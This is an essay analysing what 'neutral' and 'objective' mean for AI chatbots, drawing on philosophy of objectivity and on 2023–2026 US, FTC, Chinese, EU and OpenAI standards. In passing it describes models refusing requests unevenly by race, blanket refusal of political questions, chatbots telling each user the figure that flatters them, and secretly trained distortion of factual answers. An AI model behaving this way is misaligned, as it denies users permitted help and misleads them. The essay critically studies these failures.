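# The many meanings of "neutral" and "objective" in demands placed on AI systems

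## Four things meant by "neutral" and "objective"

Governments, public buyers, AI companies and researchers apply standards of neutrality and objectivity to AI systems, above all to large language models, the programs that write the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These standards reflect a worry about the models' influence on people. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which politically biased models shaped their users' opinions and decisions, and notes that such models already do everyday work like summarising political news.

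People can praise something as objective without saying what they mean. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas, in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004), finds that all uses of the term have one thing in common, their rhetorical force: "I endorse this and you should too". Two people can therefore agree that a chatbot must be neutral and want quite different things from it. One may want it to get the facts right, whichever party they embarrass. The other may want it to serve Republicans and Democrats equally well, or to set out both parties' positions in every reply. The US federal purchasing principles of July 2025 put "truth-seeking" next to "ideological neutrality" but leave the reader to work out how the two relate.

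### Four properties, and what can have them

**Mind-independence** means that the answer to a question, or the truth of a claim, does not depend on what anyone believes, feels or prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism* gives the example of the moon, which is spherical whatever anyone says or thinks about it. A question can be mind-independent even if people disagree about the answer or nobody knows it. For example, nobody will ever find out whether the number of stars in the galaxy is odd or even, but the answer does not depend on what anyone thinks. Questions about opinion can also be mind-independent. The share of voters who want a higher minimum wage depends trivially on what voters think, but not on what the pollster wants.

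Philosophers have long disputed whether moral questions have mind-independent answers. As the encyclopedia's entry on realism explains, a philosopher can consistently be a realist about tables and moons and reject realism about moral value. J. L. Mackie argued that no objective moral facts exist, but the entry lists more than a dozen different-sounding things he meant by "objective" in a single chapter, which is a reason to be careful with the word.

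**Accuracy** is a property of an answer. An accurate answer matches the facts or the best available evidence and expresses as much confidence as the evidence warrants. Someone who says "this will certainly eliminate jobs" when the evidence supports only "probably" has given an inaccurate answer, even if the jobs later disappear.

**Impartiality** is a property of conduct. An impartial system treats like requests alike, whichever side they come from or favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) starts from a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert: an agent is impartial in respect R toward group G exactly when it makes no difference to what the agent does in respect R which members of G gain or lose by it. On this definition, an agent is impartial only in a particular respect and toward a particular group. A professor on a hiring committee may be impartial among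 the candidates, judging them on merit, and impartial among her own children, without judging them on merit, while still putting her children ahead of everyone else's. Gert's definition also makes impartiality a property of a set of decisions, so a single reply cannot show it. An impartial procedure can still be the wrong one. A father who tosses a coin to decide which son gets an heirloom is impartial between them, but he wrongs the son to whom he had promised it.

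**Balance** is a property of content. A balanced text gives each competing position either equal space or space in proportion to something, such as that position's support among experts or the public.

Mind-independence is a property of questions, so a developer cannot build it into a chatbot. A question about the moon has a mind-independent answer however badly a system answers it. The property still matters for AI systems because it affects which of the other standards apply. When a question has a mind-independent answer and good evidence exists, a reply can be judged on its accuracy. When the question depends on values, and people cannot agree that there is a fact to get right, accuracy applies only to claims about who holds which view, why they hold it, and what its consequences are likely to be. People then ask for impartiality or balance.

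Sorting questions this way is harder than it sounds. Douglas leaves independence from all human thought out of her classification because nobody can check whether a piece of knowledge has it. In practice, we have to use a more modest test, which is whether there is evidence that people on both sides would accept as relevant to the answer.

### One question, several replies

The debate over raising the minimum wage mixes fact and value. The effect on jobs is mind-independent, but whether to go ahead depends on how one weighs higher pay for some workers against lost work for others. Many disputes over science and policy also combine the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the examples of whether transgenic crops carry too much risk and whether to phase out fossil fuels immediately.

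Suppose that a state is considering a rise from $12 to $15 an hour, and that the best evidence puts the loss at about one in a hundred of the jobs that now pay less than $15. (The figures are fictitious.) A union organiser and a restaurant owner each put the question to a chatbot, in the same words. Both might get this verdict:

> A rise to $15 would eliminate about one low-paid job in a hundred. Higher pay for the other ninety-nine workers is worth that loss, so the state should go ahead.

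The job figure is right and both people get the same treatment, but the reply leaves out the case against the rise. A system that takes sides can still be impartial. *Activism and Objectivity in Political Research* (2023) defines neutrality in a conflict as refusing to side with anyone, whereas an impartial outsider may side with one party, provided that the reasons have nothing to do with who the parties are. A judge who finds for the plaintiff is no longer neutral, but that doesn't make the judge partial. The same holds for the verdict on wages if the system would have opposed the rise had the costs been larger.

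Alternatively, both people might read this:

> Economists who favour the rise find that it would destroy no jobs, while those who oppose it find that it would destroy a third of jobs. The evidence is evenly split, and so is opinion on whether to go ahead.

The reply gives each camp a sentence, and every user gets the same text. Given the evidence assumed here, the reply is also false, an example of what critics of journalism call false balance.

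Now let the chatbot give the organiser a full page, with the correct figure, the strongest arguments for and against, and an offer to turn either into a speech. The owner gets two sentences:

> About one in a hundred low-paid jobs would disappear. Supporters care most about higher pay for the workers who keep their jobs, while opponents care most about the people who lose theirs.

Both replies are accurate and balanced, but the owner got worse service. An inspector would have to compare the two replies to see this, because the owner's reply has little wrong with it on its own. Accuracy, impartiality and balance are logically independent, since this case, the verdict and the "evenly split" reply each meet two of these standards but not the third, and the missing standard is different each time.

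A developer who wants to avoid the whole problem can have the system decline:

> I don't take part in political discussions.

Fisher and colleagues count refusal among the techniques for approximating neutrality. It produces no biased content and is hard to misunderstand. If the system refuses both the organiser and the owner, it is impartial, but it makes no claim that could be accurate, gives no position any space, and withholds a job estimate that both could have used. The loss is more serious when, for example, members of a minority ask what their rights are. If the system refuses only the owner, it is no longer impartial either, and Fisher and colleagues treat such one-sided refusal as a source of bias in the system as a whole. Changing the subject is not obviously safer. They imagine a model that is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and answers with the current percentage.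 The figure is accurate, but some readers will take it as an endorsement of the status quo.

A reply can also meet all three standards:

> Raising the minimum wage to $15 would probably eliminate about one low-paid job in a hundred. Whether that is worth it depends on how you weigh higher pay for most low-paid workers against lost work for a few. Supporters give more weight to the higher pay, while opponents give more weight to the lost work. Some opponents object to the state setting wages at all.

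| Reply | Accurate? | Impartial? | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct job figure and a verdict in favour, same text for both users | Yes, on jobs | Yes | No |
| "The evidence is evenly split", same text for both users | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correct figure and both cases, but a page for the organiser and two sentences for the owner | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refusal to both users | No claim to check | Yes | No |
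| Correct figure and both cases, same text for both users | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table has no column for mind-independence because the entry would be the same in every row. The question about jobs has a mind-independent answer, and philosophers disagree about whether the question of what the state should do has one.

Gert's definition reveals a difficulty with the "impartial" column. Suppose a chatbot tells the organiser that ninety-nine low-paid workers in a hundred would keep their jobs, and tells the owner that one in a hundred would lose theirs. Both statements are true. The chatbot flatters both users equally, since each hears the number that suits them, but it doesn't treat them equally in what they learn. A rule that demands impartiality without saying in what respect doesn't settle whether the chatbot has broken it.

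A chatbot can also be impartial between people without being impartial between causes. The philosopher Brad Hooker, whose work the encyclopedia's entry on impartiality discusses, distinguishes applying a rule impartially from the rule itself being impartial. For example, a chatbot could follow the rule "never write arguments against the minimum wage" and refuse such requests from the organiser and the owner alike. It would be treating both people impartially, but under a rule that favours one cause.

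### What philosophers and historians have meant by objectivity

Douglas distinguishes eight senses of "objective" and sorts them into three groups by where one would look to check them. Two concern dealings with the world. A result is objective if people can reliably use it as a tool to do other things, or if several independent methods converge on it. Three concern an individual's reasoning, which may be detached (the reasoner's wishes do not take the place of evidence), value-free (no values enter at all), or value-neutral (the reasoner takes a considered middle position among the values in play). The last three concern groups. A procedure may give the same result whoever carries it out, as with marking a multiple-choice test. Competent observers may simply agree, or they may agree after open argument in which each could expose the others' mistakes.

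She argues that none of the eight reduces to any other. Several of her distinctions carry over to AI. Accuracy draws on convergent evidence and on detachment. Balance is close to value-neutrality, which she describes as "reflectively centrist" and recommends only for some disputes. It suits a conflict between local industrial jobs and the health of people living nearby, but not a spectrum with racist values at one end, because there are good moral reasons to give those values no weight. She also warns that people often treat detachment, value-freedom and value-neutrality as the same thing. Finally, she notes that a rigid procedure removes the judgement of the person applying it but keeps the values of whoever designed it, which will matter to anyone who scores chatbots with a fixed test.

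Even the factual part of the minimum-wage question, how a rise affects jobs, involves value judgments. The idea that such facts can be kept free of values is roughly what philosophers call the value-free ideal, and the encyclopedia's entry on scientific objectivity goes through the objections to it. The most influential came from Richard Rudner in 1953. He argued that evidence never removes all doubt, so anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to judge how bad it would be to be wrong. A regulator who wrongly passes a drug as safe lets some people die of side effects, while one who wrongly rejects it lets others die untreated, and no experiment determines which mistake is worse. A system that states flatly that a wage rise "costs jobs" relies on a similar judgment.

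Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. The definition of accuracy above takes the same approach by requiring confidence that matches the evidence. This does not fully solve the problem, because, as Douglas has pointed out, scientists also make judgements earlier in the process. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, experts disagreed over which tissue samples to classify as cancerous, and choosing a cautious classification had consequences for public safety. Researchers who study wages face similar judgements, such as whether to count a cut in hours as a lost job. Strict value-freedom is probably unattainable, but these objections do not rule out detachment, which is a more modest demand.

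Historians reached a similar position while debating whether objectivity is possible. In *That Noble Dream* (1988), Peter Novick documented how leading American historians had praised objectivity while promoting political, ethnic and institutional causes, and he concluded that the ideal was a delusion. Thomas Haskell replied in *Objectivity is not Neutrality* (1990) that Novick's own book, careful and fair to people he disagreed with, was a fine example of the objectivity he had declared impossible. Haskell thought Novick had wrongly included neutrality in the definition of objectivity, which Haskell understands as a discipline. In a passage that U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The Reluctant Historian* (2013) reprints, he asks historians to "abandon wishful thinking, assimilate bad news", drop pleasing interpretations that fail tests of evidence and logic, and enter with sympathy into views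 they may find repugnant. A historian, or the writer of the verdict in favour of the $15 wage, can do all that and still reach a conclusion that helps one party.

The historian Mark Noll, in his review *History Wars III*, admires this account but doubts how widely it applies. Haskell relies on communities of competent people whose arguments converge over time. Noll thinks this works for explaining why the North won the American Civil War, but not for deciding whether the American Revolution was a just war, or for abortion, where each camp decides for itself who counts as competent. This distinction is close to the one between the two parts of the wage question. Noll also gives an example of how expert consensus can be wrong, and so can an answer that follows the best available evidence. In the mid-1980s a Romanian exile told him that communism was dead and might collapse any day. Noll, who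 had been reading the experts, thought the man was mad.

### Where a developer's choices enter

Developers make a language model in stages, and each stage gives them, or someone else, an opportunity to shape its political answers. They first train it on a vast body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts well how a passage continues. At this point it can continue a leaflet for either side of the wage dispute and has no settled manner. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant. They show it examples of good replies, have people or other models rate alternative replies, and adjust the model toward the kind that scores well. When people do the rating, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The last stage is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Either the developer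 or the company or agency that runs the product can write it, and can change it without retraining the model. The user may never see it.

Fisher and colleagues trace bias to the training text and to the people who give feedback, and say it is often unintentional but sometimes deliberate. The sample replies on wages could have different sources. A line in the system prompt would be enough to produce the refusal. Fisher and colleagues cite Anthropic's system prompts as an example of instructions to avoid subjective political questions, and add that such prompts often work poorly against coded language and implicit bias. The "evenly split" reply might come from raters who reward any text that mentions two camps. The uneven service could come from patterns in the training text that nobody chose or noticed.

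Replies to the same question can also vary by chance, because a model typically picks each next word from a range of probable ones. A model that is even-handed on average may still lean in a particular conversation, and the restaurant owner's two sentences might be bad luck. To find out, we would need to compare many replies to many such pairs of users.

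## What governments and public buyers ask for

The most detailed official demands for neutral AI come from the US government acting as a customer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models whose developers have followed two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order applies only to federal purchasing, and Trump wrote in it that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace. Officials at the White House budget office, the General Services Administration (GSA) and the Pentagon have since turned the principles into memos and contract terms, changing the wording. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed something similar for products sold to the public.

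### What the executive order asks for

The truth-seeking principle is mostly about accuracy. Models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", and must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order also requires models to prioritise "historical accuracy", so an honest error is presumably not good enough, even though in ordinary speech a truthful person can be sincerely mistaken. The duty covers only requests for facts or analysis, and the order doesn't specify who decides which questions have factual answers. It clearly covers a question about how many jobs a $15 minimum wage would eliminate, but probably not one about whether the state should introduce it, unless that counts as a request for "analysis".

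Models must also prioritise "scientific inquiry" and "objectivity". Objectivity can hardly mean accuracy here, because accuracy is already on the list. Of the eight senses of objectivity that Douglas distinguishes, detachment fits best, which means not letting wishes take the place of evidence. Trump complains that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) puts "preferred outcomes" ahead of truth, which would be a lack of detachment. But the order doesn't define objectivity, and a purchasing officer could just as well take it to mean keeping values out altogether or staying in the political middle.

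The principle of ideological neutrality requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". This is closest to impartiality. It does not require balance. A model could answer the question about jobs with only the correct figure, leaving out both camps' arguments, and still comply.

The order is less clear about the respect in which models must be impartial, and toward whom. Trump gives three examples of what went wrong with earlier models, and each shows a different failing:

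- One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. The pictures were inaccurate.
- Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied when the request concerned people of other races. That is a failure of impartiality, and an inspector would find it by comparing replies to matching requests.
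- A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The model got no fact wrong and, as far as the order tells us, treated no two users differently. It took a moral position that most people would find absurd.

The order's definition of DEI is just as mixed. It includes distorting facts about race or sex, which is a matter of accuracy, and discriminating by race or sex, which is a matter of impartiality. It also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, which would exclude ideas rather than errors or unequal treatment. This last part is difficult to apply literally. For example, a model can't report the many psychology experiments on unconscious bias without using the concept. The drafters presumably meant that a model should not adopt such concepts as its own view, but the concepts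 they named all come from one side of American politics. In Hooker's terms, officials could apply the rule impartially to every vendor without the rule being impartial between causes.

Under the same principle, developers shall not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs. This clause prohibits even a small slant that someone added on purpose, but not a large one that the model picked up unintentionally from its training text or from the people who rated its replies. The focus on intent makes the rule fairer to developers but harder to check, since anyone can measure the slant of a model's replies, while proving intent requires documents or witnesses.

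An exception covers judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Under the first half, the model may write a speech in favour of the $15 wage if the union organiser asks for one, because the partisanship comes from the organiser. A neutral tool, on this view, takes its direction from its user. The second half concerns disclosure. Trump instructed the budget office to let vendors meet the duty "to be transparent about ideological judgments" by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. Read literally, the exception would let a developer train a model to favour a higher minimum wage so long as users could readily find this out. The developer might still breach the preceding sentence, which requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and has no exception.

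The two principles are separate requirements, and the order has no rule for which takes priority. Its drafters seem to have thought that none was necessary, because they describe ideology as the thing that makes outputs inaccurate. A later section discusses whether the principles can conflict. As a penalty for noncompliance, each contract must charge the vendor the cost of removing the model if the agency terminates the contract after giving the vendor a reasonable time to fix the problem.

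### The budget office asks for documents

The Office of Management and Budget was responsible for telling agencies how to apply the principles. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), did so on 11 December 2025 in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo restates both principles almost word for word but drops "such as DEI" without giving a reason. The cut makes the rule against manipulating responses in favour of ideological dogmas more even-handed on its face, since it now names no particular ideology, but the order itself still contains the phrase.

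The memo covers any language model an agency buys, for any use except in national security systems, where Vought only encourages agencies to follow it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter, passed the rules on to that department's buyers. M-26-04 expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the budget director decides otherwise, while the executive order has no expiry date.

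Vought didn't define "neutral" or "objectivity" any further. He listed the papers that a vendor has to produce. At a minimum, agencies must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on benchmarks
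- resources for users, such as tutorials
- some mechanism, which can be as simple as an email inbox, for reporting outputs that violate the principles.

A vendor could supply all four without having tested the model for political slant. The more demanding requests belong to an optional "enhanced" tier, which agencies can use when they think a particular use calls for it. Under this tier, an agency can ask what the developer did in training to affect "the factuality and grounding" of outputs, which concerns accuracy, and it can ask for features that make a model cite its sources. It can also request the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations. Vought's example is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". Such a paired-prompt test could measure impartiality, but the memo sets no pass mark. The later section on verification discusses what such documents can prove.

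The memo lets agencies ask for the system prompts that tell a model how to respond when reliable information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation". Trump's order mentioned only incomplete or contradictory information. The added phrase at least suggests that some questions have no single correct answer for a model to be uncertain about. The memo doesn't tell vendors what a good answer to such a question would be.

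The memo compares the two principles only once, in a footnote. According to the footnote, truth-seeking "will likely be more relevant" than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. This seems right, because a report on a stolen password involves few political disagreements. But the footnote doesn't specify which principle should prevail when both apply, as they would for a chatbot that answers the public's questions about immigration or vaccines. In another footnote, Vought allows agencies to require additional documents for public-facing models.

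### How the GSA's contract clause changed

GSA negotiates contracts through which other agencies buy goods and services, so its standard clauses apply to many suppliers. On 6 March 2026, it published a first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system was truthful, neutral and nonpartisan, in wording largely copied from the executive order. It also named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of dogma, three months after the budget office had removed that reference.

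GSA also left out the order's exception for users. Contractors were not to intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments. A contractor could still argue that a speech written at an official's request contains the official's judgments, not its own. But while the order seems to allow a deliberate slant if the contractor publishes it, GSA's wording does not.

Another provision would have barred the system from refusing to produce outputs because of the contractor's "discretionary policies". A chatbot that declines every political question because its maker prefers to avoid controversy would probably have breached the contract, even though it treats the union organiser and the restaurant owner alike.

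The draft required contractors to evaluate outputs regularly against "verified factual sources", which tests accuracy and treats those sources as the ground truth. It also let GSA run its own automated benchmarks at any time, for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor GSA chose. GSA did not have to show contractors the questions or the scoring method.

The phrase "unsolicited ideological content" does not appear in the executive order, and it sets a different standard from the ban on intentional encoding. An inspector only has to check the output for ideological material that the user did not request. The developer's intent doesn't matter, and disclosure doesn't help, because a slant that the developer has published is still unsolicited. Suppose a labour department analyst asks how many jobs a $15 minimum wage would eliminate. If the model gives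 the right number and adds that the rise is worth it, the added opinion is unsolicited. If it instead adds a sentence from each camp, the answer is balanced, but an inspector might still object that nobody asked for either. The standard is therefore closer to neutrality, in the narrow sense of staying out of a conflict at least until asked, than to impartiality or balance. GSA's draft does not define "ideological", so the result depends heavily on who writes the benchmark.

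On 17 June, GSA opened a second draft of its clause to comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), by Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, three lawyers at Jenner & Block, compares it with the first draft. GSA had narrowed the clause in many ways and removed the limit on refusals, but had made it stricter on neutrality. Contractors would have to "ensure" compliance, and commercial efforts would no longer be enough. GSA had also removed the reference to DEI and added a list of ways ideological dogma might get into a system, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), system prompts and the documents that a model looks up. GSA would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it relied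 on them to take action against a contractor for bias. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause* (2026), a summary by another law firm, notes that the definition of the principles is still long even without the DEI wording.

Contractors complained mainly about their lack of control, since many of them sell services built on another company's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The suppliers have an obvious interest in lighter duties, but their point is sound, because a firm that rents access to a model can't inspect or redo the training in which a developer might have encoded a judgment. The budget office had already acknowledged to agencies that resellers have less information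 than developers do.

GSA issued the clause as policy at the end of September 2026 through a "class deviation", which changes the agency's purchasing rules without a formal rulemaking and lasts until GSA withdraws it or writes it into regulation. The policy took effect on 19 October, although contracting officers could use it immediately. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that answers factual questions, prioritises "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledges uncertainty.

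GSA kept most of the truth-seeking principle and dropped most of the neutrality principle. It also replaced "historical accuracy" with the broader "accuracy". All three versions use "objectivity" without defining it. The word may matter more now, because in the new clause it is the only one left in the contractor's main duty that an official could use to object to a political slant. The executive order has a separate principle about partisanship, so "objectivity" can be read narrowly there.

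The inspection rights did not shrink in the same way. GSA may still assess a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government determines. It may also suspend use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. Contractors have seven days to report any material change that materially increases "output bias". A contractor might therefore meet the accuracy duty and still have its model suspended over a slant that the contract no longer explicitly forbids. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order.

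Under Executive Order 14319, agencies must still require compliance with both principles in every new contract for a language model. An agency that relies on the GSA clause would presumably have to put the neutrality terms elsewhere in the contract.

### The Pentagon keeps both principles

Three weeks after GSA's policy came out, the Pentagon took the opposite approach and kept neutrality as a contractual duty. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who heads its office for pricing, contracting and acquisition policy, sent the armed services a memo stating that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that came with the memo: one for choosing which documents to request from vendors, one with wording for a call for bids, and one with contract language. Officials use them to "document, solicit,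 and enforce" both Unbiased AI Principles.

The Pentagon's approach follows the budget office's closely. It relies on vendor documents and, like M-26-04, accepts that sellers further from the original developer will have fewer to provide. Tenaglia described the templates as flexible, so that each part of the department can adapt them to the risk of a particular purchase. The guidance also suggests that contracts define their key terms. That would improve on every text discussed so far, but the Army and the Navy could then buy the same model under different definitions of "neutral".

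Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier used different terms in an AI strategy he issued for the department in January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises the strategy for contractors, and the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the part on bias. Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and gave the department's Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to set "benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion". Here objectivity seems to combine accuracy with detachment, in that a model gives the answer the evidence supports and its developer has not trained it to give another.

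The R Street Institute, a think tank, also published an objection: "What does objectivity mean when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities?" The answer differs for the two tasks. An adversary's intentions depend on what the adversary thinks but not on what the analyst wants, so they are mind-independent in the relevant sense, and later events may show whether the model was right. Which target to strike first depends partly on how a commander weighs military gain against the risk to civilians. A benchmark could check the facts behind a recommendation, but it would have no ground truth for scoring how the two were weighed.

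### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

The texts so far apply only to what the government buys. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would affect AI products in general, because the FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The proposal responds to executive order 14365 of December 2025, which told the agency to explain how Section 5 bears on state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. It came out on 1 July 2026. Commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July. No final version appears to have followed by early December. Even a final version would not be a regulation. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) explains that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an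 agency can give.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning. AI companies have led consumers to believe, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems are built to achieve users' objectives faithfully and accurately, so consumers reasonably expect truthful answers. A company misleads consumers if it steers its system toward some other goal without telling them. The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices".

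The FTC's (2026) announcement of the proposal cited consumers' expectations of "objectivity and accuracy", but the agency would punish deception rather than inaccuracy itself. Suppose a consumer asks what share of low-paid jobs a $15 minimum wage would eliminate, and the best evidence points to one in a hundred. If the chatbot makes up a number and answers "a third", it has hallucinated. The FTC doesn't treat hallucinations caused by technical limits as violations in themselves, although a company may not mislead people about how often they happen. If the chatbot answers "none" because the company supports the increase and quietly trained it to deny any job losses, the company may have broken the law, even though this answer is much closer to the truth. The same answer might be lawful if the company had clearly told users that its chatbot argues for higher wages.

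The FTC would therefore require a company to make clear when its system puts other objectives ahead of those that consumers requested or would expect. This overlaps with the disclosure exception in Executive Order 14319, but the FTC is more demanding about where the disclosure appears. A line "buried in terms of service" might not be enough if the company's marketing still gives the impression that users get the most accurate answer possible.

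The proposal does come with an established legal test for deception, under which the FTC asks whether a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that matters to their decisions. Applying the test to a chatbot depends on what people expect from one, and Arnold & Porter point out that the FTC's view of this is open to dispute. They also expect companies to argue that "accuracy", "objectivity" and "ideological objectives" lack clear definitions. The law firm ZwillGen goes further in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), arguing that the agency misunderstands how companies build these systems. This objection belongs with the view that no neutral model exists.

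The FTC's main example of a state law that might push companies toward deception is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The original Act gave companies broad duties to avoid outputs that could produce a "disparate impact", meaning that a practice disadvantages one group more than others even if the same rule applies to everyone. Colorado has since revised the law, but the FTC argues that companies could still be liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products. The Colorado law also requires a form of impartiality, judged by comparing outcomes between groups of people. A company that adjusts a hiring tool so that it no longer disadvantages older applicants is removing a bias by Colorado's standard, but may be adding a distortion by the FTC's unless it tells its customers.

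### China and the European Union

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require providers of services to the public in mainland China to take effective measures to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Most of these terms concern accuracy, and "diversity" is perhaps the closest to balance. The list covers only training data, and a model trained on varied and accurate text can still give slanted answers. Providers must also take steps to improve the accuracy and reliability of the output. This is a weaker requirement than in the April 2023 draft, which required generated content to be true and accurate.

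The same measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. The regulators evidently saw no contradiction between this and objectivity. The two are compatible if objectivity means only that factual claims in the training data should be correct, but not if it means neutrality between political positions, which the measures never ask for. American vendors also have to be "objective", but instead of upholding official values, they must not favour an ideological dogma.

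The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't make political neutrality a general requirement either. Its relevant duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, and did not yet apply in December 2026. These systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", which usually means how often they get their task right. Providers must state that level and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Like Colorado, the EU is concerned here with impartiality between groups of people. An ordinary chatbot that leans toward one party would mostly fall outside these duties.

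The table below lists the main phrases, the sense that fits each one best, and the test, if any, that comes with it.

| Text | Phrase | Sense | Stated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319, July 2025 | "truthful"; "historical accuracy" | Accuracy | None |
| Same | "objectivity" | Undefined; closest to detachment | None |
| Same | "neutral, nonpartisan tools" | Impartiality | None |
| Same | No judgments "intentionally" encoded, unless prompted by or accessible to the user | Developer's intention, or disclosure | Vendor may disclose system prompts, specifications or evaluations |
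| M-26-04, December 2025 | Both principles, without "such as DEI" | Accuracy and impartiality | Four minimum documents; optional results of paired-prompt tests and accuracy benchmarks, with no pass mark |
| Hegseth's strategy, January 2026 | "model objectivity" | Accuracy with detachment | Benchmarks, due within 90 days |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Both principles, without the exception for users | Accuracy and impartiality | Checks against "verified factual sources"; the government's own undisclosed benchmarks |
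| GSA draft, June 2026 | Both principles; contractor must "ensure" compliance | Accuracy and impartiality | Government benchmarks, revealed only to justify action for bias |
| GSA policy, September 2026 | "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" | Accuracy; objectivity undefined | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Same | "unsolicited ideological content" | Not taking sides unless asked | Automated government assessments |
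| Pentagon memo, October 2026 | Both principles | Accuracy and impartiality | Documents from the vendor, chosen for each purchase |
| FTC proposal, July 2026 | "suppression of accuracy" | Honesty about a system's aims | Whether a reasonable consumer is likely to be misled in a way that matters |
| China's measures, 2023 | True, accurate, objective and diverse training data | Accuracy; "diverse" is closest to balance | No numerical standard |
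| Same | "core socialist values" | None of the four; requires taking a side | No numerical standard |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "appropriate level of accuracy" | Accuracy at a task | Provider declares the level and the measure used |
| Same | Representative data, examined for bias | Impartiality between groups of people | Provider's own examination of the data |

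## What AI companies promise

AI companies set neutrality standards for their own models before any US agency put such standards in a contract, and some of the companies' standards are more precise than the federal ones. Companies can change their standards at any time, so it matters which version one reads. Their promises may still have legal weight, because the FTC's proposal would judge a company partly by what it has led consumers to expect.

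OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The first version, from May 2024, listed "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. OpenAI later dropped the rule against persuasion. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, the company embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wanted the model to make the case for taxes if a user wrote "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", and it counted it as a violation if the model replied that it wasn't there to convince anyone.

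### What OpenAI means by "objective"

The October 2025 version asks for an objective point of view by default, but what this requires depends on the question:

- On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should use evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
- On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.
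- On fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, it should say clearly that they are wrong.
- On matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should simply chat.

"Objective" therefore means accuracy for questions about the shape of the Earth, and something close to balance for questions about euthanasia. The model's answer on slavery is a moral verdict, which is neither accuracy nor balance. OpenAI explains that the model should avoid "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. Douglas similarly recommends the middle position only for some disputes.

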